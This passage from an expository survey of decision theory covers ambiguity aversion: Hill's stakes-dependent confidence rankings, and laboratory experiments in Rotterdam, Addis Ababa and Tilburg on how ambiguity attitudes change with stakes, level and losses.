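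Xue changes utilities directly, which avoids any restriction on risk attitudes. In practice, this means giving both options the same known chance of some common outcome and then improving that outcome. The improvement adds the same expected utility in every state, whatever the person's attitude to money.

Investors may instead care whether an ambiguous investment becomes more attractive as they get richer, whatever the reason. François Cherbonnier and Christian Gollier studied this question in 2015 with two definitions, one for the smooth model and one for alpha-maxmin. Their definition for the smooth model requires that if an investor is indifferent about an ambiguous investment, a little more wealth does not make it unattractive. Xue reports that this holds exactly when both u and the combined function φ(u(x)) become less concave as wealth rises. Two special cases show why both matter.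 With only one candidate model, φ has no effect and u alone determines the choice. If each candidate model makes a single result certain, the investor acts like an expected utility maximiser with the utility function φ(u(x)).

For alpha-maxmin, Cherbonnier and Gollier require that an investment unattractive at one wealth level also be unattractive at every lower level. The weight on the worst case is fixed, so the requirement restricts only the utility function u.

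Neither definition isolates the attitude to ambiguity. A maxmin investor with logarithmic utility for wealth meets the alpha-maxmin definition, although its premium in utils never changes with level. A smooth investor with u(x) = ln x and φ(t) = −e^(−t) also has constant absolute ambiguity aversion in utils. Its combined function is φ(u(x)) = −1/x. Both −1/x and ln x become less concave as x rises, so this investor meets the smooth definition and grows more willing to take ambiguous investments as it becomes richer.

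## Requiring more confidence when more is at stake

An agent can use a wider set of probabilities for a large gamble than for a small one without changing its mind about the facts. Hill suggests that it may believe the bad state's probability is at most 0.4, and believe more firmly that it is at most 0.6. His maxim is that higher stakes call for more confidence, so only the firmer belief may guide the decision about the large gamble.

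His example is a regional governor who has to decide whether to allow a factory whose fumes would damage the local maize if the wind carried them that far. The meteorologists disagree, but the governor thinks a probability of at most 1 in 100,000 represents their views well enough, and he approves the factory. The project then falls through, and he is asked to allow genetically modified maize on the same land instead. The possible harm is now cross-pollination with ordinary maize, and both the harm and the benefits are a thousand times larger. The probability is the same, because pollen and fumes travel on the same winds. But the governor hesitates, because he was confident enough in the estimate to approve the factory, but not confident enough to risk permanent damage to the region's crops.

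### Two bets on one urn

Hill restates the problem with an urn of a million balls, each red or blue. The governor knows for certain that at least one ball is red and that at most 10,000 are. His advisers have not been able to count the balls, but they estimate that at most ten are red. He values every dollar equally, and considers two bets:

| Bet | If blue | If red | Lowest expected value, up to 10,000 red | Lowest expected value, up to ten red |
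|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | +$10 million | −$1,000 million | −$0.1 million | $9.99 million |
| Small | +$10,000 | −$1 million | −$100 | $9,989.90 |

Suppose the governor prices the large bet at −$0.1 million. A maxmin agent who ignored the advisers and relied only on what is certain would do the same, since, in millions of dollars, 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −0.1. The small bet is the large one divided by 1,000, so an agent with a fixed set must price it at −$100 and refuse it. If the governor trusts his advisers when less is at stake, he prices it at 0.99999 × 10,000 − 0.00001 × 1,000,000 = $9,989.90 and accepts.

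### Nested sets of probabilities

To represent beliefs held with more or less confidence, Hill replaces the single set of probabilities with a confidence ranking, a family of nested, closed, convex sets. Each set stands for a level of confidence, and the agent holds a judgement at that level if it is true under every probability in the set. Larger sets stand for higher confidence because fewer judgements are true throughout them. For example, the governor's ranking could include a small set in which the probability of red is at most 0.00001 and a large one in which it is at most 0.01. The governor would then hold the 0.01 bound with more confidence, because it is true throughout both sets, while the 0.00001 bound is true throughout only the small one.

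Statistical data can provide such a ranking. Suppose the 95 percent confidence interval for the probability that a reactor part fails is 0.0002 to 0.0005, and the 99 percent interval is 0.00005 to 0.00065. An engineer who relies only on these data is more confident that the probability is below 0.00065 than that it is above 0.0002.

The second ingredient is the cautiousness coefficient, a function D that assigns one of the sets to each level of stakes and never assigns a smaller set to higher stakes. In the version that Hill works out in detail, the stakes of an act f depend on its worst consequence:

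σ(f) = −(lowest utility u(f(s)) in any state the agent does not rule out).

The agent values the act by its lowest expected utility over the set that these stakes select:

V(f) = min over q in D(σ(f)) of Σ q(s) u(f(s)).

An engineer choosing technology for a nuclear plant would first identify the worst result, a major accident. She would then decide how much confidence the decision requires, say 99.9 percent, and evaluate each technology at the worst probability in the 99.9 percent confidence interval. For a smelting plant, where failure does less harm, she might use the same data but only a 95 percent interval.

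If the ranking contains only one set, the rule is ordinary maxmin. If its smallest set contains a single probability, the agent maximizes expected utility when the stakes are low.

### Half of certainty independence

Certainty independence requires that diluting an act and a sure thing with another sure thing never change which the agent prefers. But dilution can change the worst consequence, and Hill therefore keeps only half of the requirement. His axiom, S-independence (for "stakes-corrected"), applies to any act f, sure things c and d, and weight α strictly between 0 and 1:

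- If d is at least as good as the worst consequence of f, then f ≿ c implies αf + (1 − α)d ≿ αc + (1 − α)d.
- If d is at most as good as the worst consequence of f, then c ≿ f implies αc + (1 − α)d ≿ αf + (1 − α)d.

Raising the stakes can thus never make someone switch from the sure option to the uncertain act. Take a person who values every dollar equally and would rather lose $12.50 for sure than risk losing $50. By the axiom, this person must also prefer a sure loss of $250 to the same risk of losing $1,000. Certainty independence adds the converse, that anyone who avoids the $1,000 risk must also avoid the $50 one. Hill rejects this converse.

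He adjusts two other maxmin axioms in the same way, so that they compare acts as if the stakes were equal. He then proves that an agent's preferences satisfy all the axioms exactly when they fit the rule, and that only one confidence ranking fits those preferences.

As a result, the agent need not always like mixtures. Consider an act that gives 400 utils if an event happens and −100 if not, and another that gives 50 if it happens and −25 if not. Suppose the highest probability that the event does not happen is 0.2 when the worst consequence is −25, 0.72 when it is −81.25 and 0.73 when it is −100. Both acts are then worth 35. A mixture of three parts the first act and one part the second gives 312.50 if the event happens and −81.25 if not, and is worth only 29. Hill considers this reasonable, because both acts do better when the event happens and so neither hedges the other.

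### What follows from counting the worst consequence

The rule settles how caution responds to level and to scale. Let m be the utility of an act's worst consequence. Adding k utils in every state raises m by k, so D selects the same set or a smaller one. The lowest expected utility over a smaller set can't be lower, and therefore

V(f + k) ≥ V(f) + k for every k ≥ 0.

The premium never rises with level, which is decreasing absolute ambiguity aversion.

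Multiplying the utilities by a factor t above 1 changes the worst consequence from m to tm, and the effect depends on the sign of m:

- If the act can lose (m < 0), its worst consequence gets worse. The set stays the same or grows, V(t·f) ≤ tV(f), and the premium's share of the act rises or stays the same.
- If the act has only gains (m > 0), its worst consequence gets better. The set stays the same or shrinks, V(t·f) ≥ tV(f), and the share falls or stays the same.
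- If the worst consequence is exactly 0, the share does not change.

As a numerical example, suppose the baseline probability of the bad state is 0.1 and the highest probability in the selected set is 0.35 + 0.0025σ, kept between 0.1 and 0.6.

| Profile | Baseline mean | Highest probability of bad state | Value | Premium | Premium as share of mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 0.8 | 0.353 | 0.295 | 0.505 | 63% |
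| (10, −10) | 8 | 0.375 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 69% |
| (100, −100) | 80 | 0.6 | −20 | 100 | 125% |
| (3, 1) | 2.8 | 0.348 | 2.305 | 0.495 | 18% |
| (30, 10) | 28 | 0.325 | 23.5 | 4.5 | 16% |
| (300, 100) | 280 | 0.1 | 280 | 0 | 0% |

From a status quo of 0, this agent accepts the running gamble for any amount below 60 utils, because the probability in the fourth-to-last column's place reaches ½ when the worst consequence is −60. With 20 extra utils in every state, it accepts the gamble for amounts up to 80. Once an act could lose 100 utils or more, the set can't widen further, and the agent behaves like a maxmin agent with a limit of 0.6.

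The pattern depends on the point from which one scales. Baillon and Placido's definition scales from the worst possible outcome. If that outcome has utility 0, no act can have a negative worst consequence, so relative aversion under this rule is constant or decreasing. The governor's growing caution is consistent with this, because he scales from the status quo and his bets can leave him worse off than that.

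### A remote disaster

Measuring the stakes by the worst consequence ignores how likely that consequence is. Suppose there is a one-in-a-billion chance that an asteroid strikes and leaves the agent at −1,000 utils, whatever it has chosen. Every option then has the same worst consequence, so the agent in the table would use the limit of 0.6 in all its decisions and refuse the running gamble even for 1 util. If it ruled out the asteroid completely, it would accept that gamble again, although the probability had changed by only a billionth.

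One can avoid this by treating the asteroid as a known chance within each state instead of as a state of its own. Hill's framework allows it, because a consequence may itself be a lottery with known odds, valued at its expected utility. The asteroid then lowers every utility by about a millionth of a util and hardly affects the stakes. But this makes the agent's caution depend on how someone happened to list the states, which is awkward for a rule meant for real decisions.

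Hill chose the worst consequence as a definite example of a measure of the stakes and does not claim that it is the best one. *Incomplete preferences and confidence* (Hill 2016) allows many measures and attaches the stakes to a choice between two options. The table applies five measures from the two papers to the choice between taking the running gamble and declining it.

| Measure of stakes | Gamble for 1 util | Gamble for 10 utils | For 1 util, 20 utils worse off | For 1 util, with the asteroid |
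|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst consequence of either option, as a loss | 1 | 10 | 21 | 1,000 |
| Best consequence of either option | 1 | 10 | −19 | 1 |
| Widest range between an option's best and worst | 2 | 20 | 2 | 1,001 |
| Largest difference between the options in one state | 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Expected loss below 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 20 | 0.1 |

All five measures rise with scale, but they otherwise differ. The largest difference between the options isn't affected by the asteroid, which the agent can't influence, or by the agent's general misfortune. The expected loss takes probability into account, so the asteroid adds almost nothing to it. But calculating it requires a probability, and the agent may have little confidence in any.

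Measuring the stakes by an act's worst consequence does have one technical advantage. Improving the act's result in some state can't make its worst consequence worse, so it never widens the set of probabilities. If the stakes are instead the range between the best and worst consequences, an improvement can widen the set. Suppose a bet pays either a prize or nothing, and the highest probability of getting nothing is 0.2 for a range of 10 utils and 0.6 for a range of 15. The bet is then worth 8 utils with a prize of 10 but only 6 with a prize of 15. The agent values the bet less when the prize is larger, which is the same fault that disqualifies a plain variance penalty.

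### Separating belief from taste

Under maxmin, a wide set of probabilities can mean either that a person knows little or that they particularly dislike not knowing. Hill's model separates the two. The confidence ranking represents the person's beliefs and how confident they are in them, and the cautiousness coefficient represents how willing they are to act on beliefs they hold with limited confidence. Hill proves that if two people have the same utility function and confidence ranking, the first is more ambiguity averse than the second exactly when the first person's coefficient selects a set at least as large as the second's at every level of stakes.

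Hill (2018), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, illustrates the difference with a billion-dollar bet on drawing a black ball from an urn of unknown composition. One person considers every probability of black from 0 to 1, while another considers only those from 0.25 to 0.75. If both rank their beliefs by confidence in the same way, the first also believes that the probability is at least 0.25, but won't rely on that belief when the stakes are this high.

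The smooth ambiguity model offers a similar separation, with beliefs in the weights on the candidate probabilities and taste in the curve φ. It also allows an agent to accept a small gamble and refuse a large one. Hill therefore extends the governor's pattern of choice to distinguish the two models. Suppose that whenever a version of the large bet, rescaled or shifted by a constant, could lose more than $10 million, the governor ignores his advisers and applies the limit of 10,000 red balls. No smooth agent with a concave φ can make these choices and still accept the small bet. In outline, the proof runs:

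1. The governor accepts the small bet, so he gives some weight to candidates under which its expected value is positive.
2. Enlarge the small bet until it could lose more than $10 million and those candidates put its expected value above $15,000. By assumption, mixing this bet with a sure loss of more than $10 million changes his valuation exactly in proportion. In the smooth model, the premium shrinks faster than the bet as such a mixture approaches the sure loss. The two fit together only if the premium is zero.
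3. With a concave φ, a zero premium means that φ is straight over the whole range of expected values that the candidates give. Repeating the argument for other mixtures shows that φ is straight from −$1,000 million to $10,000.
4. The small bet lies within that range, so shifting it by a constant shifts its value equally. Lowered by $10 million in both states, it could lose $11 million and is worth −$10,000,100 by assumption. Without the shift it must be worth −$100, but the governor accepts it.

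The argument requires exact proportionality for every bet above the $10 million line. Hill's rule gives this if the set stops growing there, but no experiment could establish it so precisely. The proof shows that the two models differ, but it doesn't show which one describes cautious people better.

Hill also objects more generally to using the smooth model as advice. Someone who can put precise weights on the candidate probabilities can average them into a single probability, and Hill asks why they shouldn't just use that. Marinacci (2015) answers that people may reasonably treat randomness in the world differently from their own ignorance of how the world works. Hill replies with a case in which experts report a distribution that reflects only their ignorance. In one version they are very confident in it, and in the other they give it only because someone insists on a number. A smooth agent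 must decide the same way in both, because the model gives experts no way to express the difference.

### When confidence runs out

So far the agent always reaches a verdict, because it turns pessimistic when its confidence falls short. It could instead have no preference. In Hill's 2016 theory, a person's preference between two options is indeterminate exactly when their confidence in the relevant beliefs is too low for the stakes. Hill assumes that people are fully confident in their utilities, so they can be unsure only about facts.

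Suppose fifteen draws from an urn, with replacement, have produced nine black balls and six white. A bet that wins $15 on black and loses $10 on white is favourable if the probability of black is above 0.4. A standard statistical test rejects 0.4 at the 10 percent level, which may be enough evidence for risking $10. If the bet instead wins $1.5 million or loses $1 million, a person might want a stricter test, which the fifteen draws would not pass. That person would then prefer the small bet to not betting, but have no settled view on the large one.

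Formally, g is at least as good as f when

Σ p(s) u(g(s)) ≥ Σ p(s) u(f(s)) for all p in D(f, g),

where D(f, g) is the set that the stakes of this choice select. The economist Truman Bewley had proposed a similar unanimity rule with one fixed set in 1986. With a set that grows, a preference can lapse as the stakes rise but can never reverse. Transitivity weakens in the same way. Someone might gladly add a $10 bet on an ambiguous event to any portfolio they could hold, yet have no view on adding a thousand such bets at once.

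A person without a preference can often keep the status quo or put off the decision. Hill distinguishes two strategies for when they have to choose. The first is to respect confidence. The person uses only the beliefs that are firm enough for the stakes, and chooses cautiously by comparing the options' lowest expected utilities over D(f, g). A government does this, for example, if it bases its climate policy only on established science and ignores less certain expert opinion. The second is to go on hunches, as an entrepreneur with a gut feeling does. Since the person has to choose anyway, they use all their beliefs, even the weakest, and compare the lowest expected utilities over the smallest set in the ranking. If that set contains a single probability, this is the same as maximising expected utility. Two people with the same beliefs and doubts can therefore behave differently, one like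 a textbook Bayesian and the other like a very cautious maxmin agent.

Respecting confidence can lead to cycles when the stakes are set separately for each pair of options. In one of Hill's examples, the probability of the first of two states lies within ε of 0.6, where ε is the worst loss in the pair divided by 10,000. The options are f = (500, 500), g = (4,100, −2,000) and h = (1,000, 0).

- Between f and g, the worst loss is 2,000, so the probability ranges from 0.4 to 0.8. At worst g is worth 440, so f wins.
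- Between g and h, the range is the same. At worst h is worth 400, so g wins.
- Between f and h, there is nothing to lose, so the probability is exactly 0.6. Then h is worth 600, and h wins.

The person prefers f to g, g to h and h to f. The cycle disappears if each option's stakes stay the same whatever it is compared with. Then h is always worth 600, f 500 and g 440. Hill proves that, given a continuity condition, any way of completing the preferences that is transitive and respects confidence must evaluate each option with a set that depends only on that option. If an option's worst consequence determines its stakes and the person's attitude is cautious, the result is Hill's 2013 rule.

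Indecision can also block beneficial trades. Suppose a trader will have $1,125 in one state and $375 in the other, while a partner will have the reverse. Both are risk averse, and swapping $375 would leave each with a safe $750. Both think the states are equally likely, but for the trader this is only a tentative best guess. The partner agrees to the swap, while the trader will agree only if it is attractive at every probability they consider. With Hill's utility function, that requires the probability of the trader's better state to be no higher than 0.75. At these stakes the trader considers probabilities up to 0.875, and so refuses. The trader would accept a swap of $250, because the highest probability considered is then 0.75 and the smaller swap is attractive even at that probability. In some markets of this kind, no finite number of trades reaches an efficient allocation. Hill suggests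 that this could help explain why the public resists large reforms after an economic shock even when economists agree on their benefits, and why smaller steps in the same direction might succeed. He also predicts that markets may be slower to reach equilibrium when investors have little confidence, as after a crash, but he knew of no empirical tests of this.

### From theory to policy

Hill's 2018 defence of the approach starts from a principle of appropriateness, that tools should suit the task. For example, a medium-sized hammer will do for a bookcase, but a building needs a wrecking ball. Similarly, it would be pedantic to demand near-certainty for a trivial choice and irresponsible to rely on a hunch when lives are at stake.

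He also answers the charge that such an agent can be exploited. A Dutch book is a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. According to a well-known argument, only people whose betting prices obey the laws of probability are safe from one. Hill points out that this argument rests on the assumptions that a person would buy and sell each bet at the same price and that this price stays in proportion to the prize. Someone who knows only that an urn of 100 balls has at least 10 black and 20 white might pay at most $100,000 for a million-dollar bet on black, and sell it for no less than $800,000. For a one-dollar bet on black, they might pay well over 10 cents. He shows that prices derived from a confidence ranking in this way do not allow a Dutch book. He leaves aside how confidence should change with new evidence.

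For public decisions, Hill proposes that experts supply the confidence ranking and policy makers supply the cautiousness coefficient. The experts only have to say which judgements they are more confident in, whereas variational preferences and the smooth model require numbers that are harder to obtain, such as a penalty or a weight for each probability distribution. Policy makers still have the difficult task of deciding how much confidence each level of stakes demands, which the theory leaves to their values.

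Climate science already reports confidence separately from probability. *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Policy Making* (Hill 2025) uses the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's findings on climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, as its motivating case. The panel's best estimate is 3°C. The panel has high confidence that the figure is "likely" (at least 66 percent probable) to be between 2.5 and 4°C, but only medium confidence that it is "very likely" (at least 90 percent probable) to be below 5°C.

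A decision that requires only medium confidence can use both judgements, so the probability of a sensitivity above 5°C is at most 0.10. A decision that requires high confidence can use only the first, which allows a probability of up to 0.34. Suppose a protective measure lowers welfare by 1 util and prevents a loss of 5 utils that would occur only above 5°C. If medium confidence is enough, doing nothing has an expected value of −0.5 at worst, compared with −1 for the measure, so a government following the rule would not take it. If both amounts are a thousand times larger and the government demands high confidence, doing nothing is worth −1,700 at worst, compared with −1,000 for the measure, so the government acts. The same rule that led the governor to refuse a project leads this government to intervene, because here doing nothing is the option with the uncertain disaster.

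Some people disagree that governments should decide this way. Hill quotes the philosopher John Broome, who advised in 2012 that people without firm probabilities should estimate them as best they can and still decide by expected value. Belief and taste may also be harder to separate in practice than in the model. The panel's guidance, which Hill reproduces, warns that readers may interpret words such as "likely" differently depending on how serious they think the consequences would be. A policy maker who interprets the words this way and then applies a cautiousness coefficient would count the stakes twice.

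## What experiments find when the stakes change

In theory, the ambiguity premium can rise, fall or stay the same as the stakes change. Baillon and Placido ran what they describe as the first tests of whether ambiguity aversion is constant in level and in scale.

Subjects could win €30 or nothing. For each ambiguous bet, they chose repeatedly between the bet and lotteries that paid €30 with various known probabilities. The probability at which a subject switched, called the bet's probability equivalent, serves as the bet's utility.

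### Adding winning balls and losing balls

Every bet depended on the same ten balls, which were yellow or green in unknown proportion, with at least one of each. The main urn also held five red and five black balls. If y of the ten balls are yellow, a bet on yellow has a y/20 chance of winning.

Baillon and Placido raised the chance of winning by making red a winning colour too. The chance is then (y + 5)/20, which is ¼ higher whatever y is. If black also wins, the chance is ½ higher in total. Under constant absolute ambiguity aversion, the probability equivalent must rise by exactly the same amount, ¼ or ½.

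They changed the scale by varying the number of losing balls. Removing the red and black balls doubles the chance of winning a bet on yellow, from y/20 to y/10, for every y. They also added 10 or 40 losing blue balls to the bet that wins on yellow, red or black, which lowers its chance of winning from (y + 10)/20 to (y + 10)/30 or (y + 10)/60. Under constant relative ambiguity aversion, the probability equivalent must change in the same proportion as the chance of winning. Repeating the bets with green in place of yellow gave four tests of level and six of scale.

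Baillon and Placido recruited 78 people with an average age of 21.5 at Erasmus University Rotterdam and paid each €5 plus the result of one choice. They dropped eight who had picked clearly inferior options at least three times, which left 70.

In all four level tests, the average probability equivalent rose by 0.02 to 0.04 more than constant absolute aversion predicts. In all six scale tests, the smaller bet's probability equivalent was 0.01 to 0.03 below the predicted fraction of the larger bet's. The averages therefore favour decreasing absolute aversion and decreasing relative aversion. Nine of the ten results were significant at 5 percent or better, and the other, from a level test, was significant only at 10 percent.

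The approximate premiums follow from these averages. Each row of the table combines a bet on yellow with the matching bet on green, so any belief that one of these colours is more common cancels out.

| Winning colours | Balls in the urn | Chance of winning | Probability equivalent | Premium in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 10 yellow or green | 50% | 48% | 2 |
| Yellow | 10 yellow or green, 5 red, 5 black | 25% | 21% | 4 |
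| Yellow, red | 10 yellow or green, 5 red, 5 black | 50% | 48.5% | 1.5 |
| Yellow, red, black | 10 yellow or green, 5 red, 5 black | 75% | 74% | 1 |
| Yellow, red, black | 10 yellow or green, 5 red, 5 black, 40 blue | 25% | 23% | 2 |

In the main urn, the premium falls from 4 points to 1 as more colours win. Four points of a €30 prize is €1.20.

The scale tests are harder to interpret. Adding the red and black balls as losers halves the average chance of winning on yellow, yet the premium doubles from 2 points to 4. This change reduces both the scale of the bet and the subject's average chance of winning. To separate the two effects, we can compare the bet on yellow in the ten-ball urn with the bet on yellow or red in the main urn. Both win half the time on average, but the possible chances run from 0.1 to 0.9 in the ten-ball urn and only from 0.3 to 0.7 in the main urn. A premium proportional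 to scale would fall from 2 points to 1. The estimate is 1.5, which is well within sampling error of 1. The evidence for decreasing relative aversion may therefore come mostly from the lower average chance of winning.

### Small effects and mixed subjects

Many people overweight small chances and underweight large ones, which could produce effects of this size without any change in ambiguity aversion. An extra ¼ chance may feel like more or less than ¼ depending on the chance it is added to. These distortions are strongest near certainty, so Baillon and Placido included at least one yellow and one green ball to ensure that no bet was certain to win or lose. They calculated that a common form of probability weighting would then bias the level tests by at most 5 percent, even if the distortion were unusually strong. But 5 percent of a probability equivalent of 0.5 is 0.025, about as large as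 the effects they found. The scale tests that compare the ten-ball urn with the main urn are even more vulnerable to this bias.

They therefore also classified each subject separately, left out the most vulnerable tests, and counted an attitude as constant if the average deviation was within 5 percent.

| | Relative aversion increasing | Constant | Decreasing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute aversion increasing | 5 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
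| Constant | 5 | 18 | 6 | 29 |
| Decreasing | 0 | 6 | 25 | 31 |
| Total | 10 | 26 | 34 | 70 |

Of the 70 subjects, 31 had decreasing absolute aversion and 29 had constant absolute aversion. But only 29 of the 70 were ambiguity averse overall, while 35 were close to neutral and six liked ambiguity. Among the 29 averse subjects, absolute aversion was decreasing for 15 and constant for 10. The other 16 subjects with decreasing absolute aversion were not averse on average, and some of them avoided ambiguity when their prospects were poor and sought it when their prospects were good.

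The payment method may have hidden some aversion. A subject who expects to be paid for one randomly chosen bet can hedge across the experiment by betting on yellow in some tasks and on green in others. To discourage this, Baillon and Placido selected the paid choice before the session, in a sealed envelope, but they note that this may not remove the problem.

### Which models fit

Maxmin expected utility predicts constant absolute and constant relative ambiguity aversion, which fits the 18 subjects in the middle cell of the table. Variational preferences also allow constant absolute aversion with increasing relative aversion, which adds five subjects and brings the total to 23 of 70. Only seven of the 29 ambiguity-averse subjects fit. Chateauneuf and Faro's confidence preferences, which have constant relative and decreasing absolute aversion, could cover another six of the 70.

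The largest group, 25 subjects, showed decreasing aversion in both senses, which contradicts variational preferences on both level and scale. The drop in aversion as the level rises could explain the scale result, so the two failures are not independent. A smooth ambiguity agent with the curve t + √t has decreasing aversion in both senses. Hill's rule, with stakes set by the worst consequence, also allows this pattern in principle, but in these bets the worst consequence improves only if the known chance of winning within each state counts towards it.

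Baillon and Placido also asked how ambiguity aversion would change as people became wealthier. They could classify only the 50 subjects whose aversion to known risks stayed constant as the amounts rose. Ambiguity aversion would fall for 18 of them, stay constant for 18 and rise for 14. Among the 22 risk-averse subjects, it would rise for 10 and fall for 3.

These figures come from the bets already described, and no subject was actually made richer. For risk-averse subjects, Baillon and Placido assumed that extra wealth acts like a reduction in scale. But their scale tests shrink a bet towards the worst outcome, while extra wealth shrinks the differences in utility and also makes the person better off. The two changes are equivalent only if the premium doesn't depend on level, but it did for most subjects with decreasing relative aversion. The wealth figures are therefore much weaker evidence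 than the level tests.

### Doubling the money

The prize in Rotterdam was always €30, so the stakes rose only through the chance of winning it. In *Stake effects on ambiguity attitudes for gains and losses*, Bouchouicha, Martinsson and colleagues (2017) varied the amount of money instead. At Addis Ababa University, 83 students made choices with up to 120 Ethiopian birr at stake, and another 62 made the same choices with every amount doubled. The 120 birr had the purchasing power of about €20 and was 20 to 25 percent of a typical participant's monthly spending.

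Each student valued bets on two urns of eight numbered balls. The transparent urn held each number from 1 to 8 once. In the opaque urn, some numbers could be missing and others could appear several times. In one set of bets, between one and seven of the eight numbers won a prize. In another set, the chosen numbers triggered a loss, which came out of money the experimenters had given the students. Bouchouicha and colleagues measured ambiguity aversion by how much lower a student's valuations were for the opaque urn than for the transparent one, as a share of the sum at stake. They fitted a straight line through each student's valuations and compared the two urns at low and high probabilities.

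| Bet | Effect of doubling the stakes on ambiguity aversion | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikely gain | slightly lower | 0.083 |
| Likely gain | higher | 0.002 |
| Unlikely loss | higher | 0.006 |
| Likely loss | lower | 0.028 |

The opposing changes roughly cancelled out, so average ambiguity aversion did not change significantly for gains or for losses.

The unlikely loss most resembles the running gamble, in which the bad state has a baseline probability of 0.1. For unlikely losses, larger stakes made people more cautious about ambiguity, as variational preferences and Hill's rule both allow, but not about known risks of loss. When losses were likely, people became more attracted to the ambiguous urn as the stakes doubled, which no model with an always positive premium can explain.

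The data were noisy. Bouchouicha and colleagues excluded 32 students whose valuations moved the wrong way as the probabilities changed, although including them left the overall pattern unchanged. Doubling the stakes is also a modest increase, and the most anyone could win or lose was 240 birr, less than half a typical month's spending.

The two experiments differ on how ambiguity aversion varies with the chance of winning. In Rotterdam the premium was largest when winning was unlikely. In Addis Ababa, with the smaller prize, students were clearly averse to ambiguity when winning was likely but not when it was unlikely. It may matter that the red and black balls in Rotterdam raised the chance of winning without adding ambiguity, whereas in Addis Ababa every additional winning number came from the ambiguous urn. A later experiment, *A test of (weak) certainty independence* (2023), also found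 choices that conflict with both forms of the axiom, and concluded that models should let ambiguity attitudes depend on the chances of winning.

### From gains to losses

A change in level can also turn a gain into a loss. Suppose a bet adds 10 utils if a red ball is drawn and nothing if a black one is. If both results are lowered by 10, the bet loses 10 utils on black and nothing on red. An agent whose premium doesn't depend on level must prefer the same urn in both cases.

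Trautmann and Wakker (2018), in *Making the Anscombe-Aumann approach to ambiguity suitable for descriptive applications*, tested this with 45 students at Tilburg University. The students chose between Ellsberg's known and unknown urns. The gain was €10 and the loss had to be equally large in utility, so Trautmann and Wakker first found, for each student, the loss that would exactly offset an equal chance of winning €10. In this step, they added the same chances of winning €10 and losing €20 to both options, because people often depart from expected utility when one option is certain.

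Each student made two choices about gains and two about losses, one for each colour. On average, they chose the known urn 1.49 times out of two for gains and 1.20 times for losses, a statistically significant difference. For gains, 28 of the 45 students avoided the unknown urn both times and six chose it both times. For losses, 21 avoided it both times and 12 chose it both times. As a group, the students were clearly averse to ambiguous gains, but their choices about losses did not differ significantly from neutrality.

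The weaker aversion to ambiguous losses also appears outside Tilburg. In *Off the Charts*, l'Haridon, Vieider and colleagues (2017) studied almost 3,000 students in 30 countries and found ambiguity aversion for gains in every country, but much weaker aversion for losses.

People in Rotterdam became less averse to ambiguity as their prospects improved, but people in Tilburg were less averse after a fall of 10 utils had turned the gains into losses. A rule whose premium can only fall as utility rises therefore fits the Rotterdam result but not the Tilburg one. The same is true of Hill's rule, which never becomes less cautious when the worst consequence gets worse.

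Trautmann and Wakker explain their result by reference dependence, meaning that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a neutral point and have a separate ambiguity attitude for each. Their model replaces the single capacity of Choquet expected utility with two, one for gains and one for losses. When all outcomes are gains, the premium in this model doesn't depend on their level, so the model can't explain Baillon and Placido's level tests, in which nobody could lose. To fit both sets of results, a model would need different attitudes to gains and losses and a premium that changes with the level of gains.

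### How far choices depart from expected utility

These experiments assume that a person has stable preferences and are designed to identify which kind. Dembo and colleagues also tested that assumption. They used data from an experiment that David Ahn and colleagues published in 2014, in which 154 people each faced 50 budgets and chose among three assets, two of them ambiguous.

Each subject received an efficiency score between 0 and 1 for each theory. A score of 0.9 means the subject's budgets would have to shrink by 10 percent for the choices to stop contradicting the theory. Only 20 subjects chose exactly as if they were maximising some utility function, and no subject's choices fit expected utility exactly.

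| Theory | Subjects scoring above 0.9 |
|---|---|
| Expected utility with equal probabilities | 28.6% |
| Alpha-maxmin | 39.6% |
| Any rule that respects dominance under equal probabilities | 44.8% |
| Better of alpha-maxmin and the equal-probability rules for each subject | 50.0% |
| Any rule that respects dominance and treats the two ambiguous assets alike | 68.2% |

One subject almost always bought nearly equal amounts of the two ambiguous assets, which removes the ambiguity from a portfolio. The subject scored 0.66 for expected utility, 0.85 for alpha-maxmin and 0.94 for maximising any utility function. But subjects like this do not explain most departures from expected utility. In a matching experiment, 168 people knew that all three probabilities were 1/3, and the scores for expected utility were very similar. People often made inconsistent choices even when there was no ambiguity to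 avoid.

The study doesn't separate the effects of level and scale. Alpha-maxmin has constant aversion in both senses, and Dembo and colleagues did not test the smooth model because its predictions depend on the units of utility. They can only put an upper limit on what such models might add. The last row of the table covers any rule of this kind, including those with changing aversion. At the 0.9 threshold, these rules could fit at most 18 percent of subjects beyond the 50 percent that the simpler ones already fit.

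### From observed to recommended attitudes

Experimenters do not treat every common choice as a good one. Baillon and Placido dropped people who repeatedly picked inferior options. Bouchouicha and colleagues dropped nearly a quarter of their students because their preferences broke basic principles of rationality. Dembo and colleagues regard choices that violate dominance as mistakes, however many people make them. If violating dominance is not justified by how many people do it, neither is decreasing ambiguity aversion, which needs a separate argument.

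Trautmann and Wakker also separate how people choose from how they ought to choose. They relax the assumption that people maximize expected utility when the odds are known, because people violate it, but they leave open whether people ought to satisfy it.

The gain-loss results are a clear case where copying people's attitudes could go wrong. In Addis Ababa the students' losses came out of money they had just received, so the same final sums could be described as smaller gains. Someone who copied the observed attitudes would have to choose differently depending on the description. Trautmann and Wakker measured the loss in utils, which already allowed for any good reasons a person may have to care about losing what they already have. The remaining difference was in how people treat unknown probabilities, and it is hard to see why that should depend on which outcome counts as zero.

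Choices are better evidence against the claim that an axiom is too obvious to need defending. But these experiments recorded people's immediate choices, not what they would stand by after learning which axiom they had broken. Someone shown that their urn choices reverse when both results fall by 10 utils might defend the reversal or correct it.

Choices also matter when the aim is to decide as a particular person would. A financial adviser could measure a client's probability equivalents and follow them. The average subject would be a poor guide to the client, since constant and decreasing aversion were almost equally common in Rotterdam. The adviser would also have to measure the client's attitude to the right kind of uncertainty. Baillon and Placido repeated their bets with urns whose contents depended on whether the Dutch stock index rose or fell that day. The subjects had avoided ambiguity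 in the ordinary urns but were neutral towards it on average in these, so Baillon and Placido could not apply the tests for changing aversion.

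## Many small decisions, new information and consistency

The rules described so far evaluate one act at a time, but people make many decisions and learn things in between. A rule that seems sensible for a single gamble can lead an agent to accept gambles one by one that it would reject together, to abandon its own plans, or to refuse free information.

### A hundred gambles on one event

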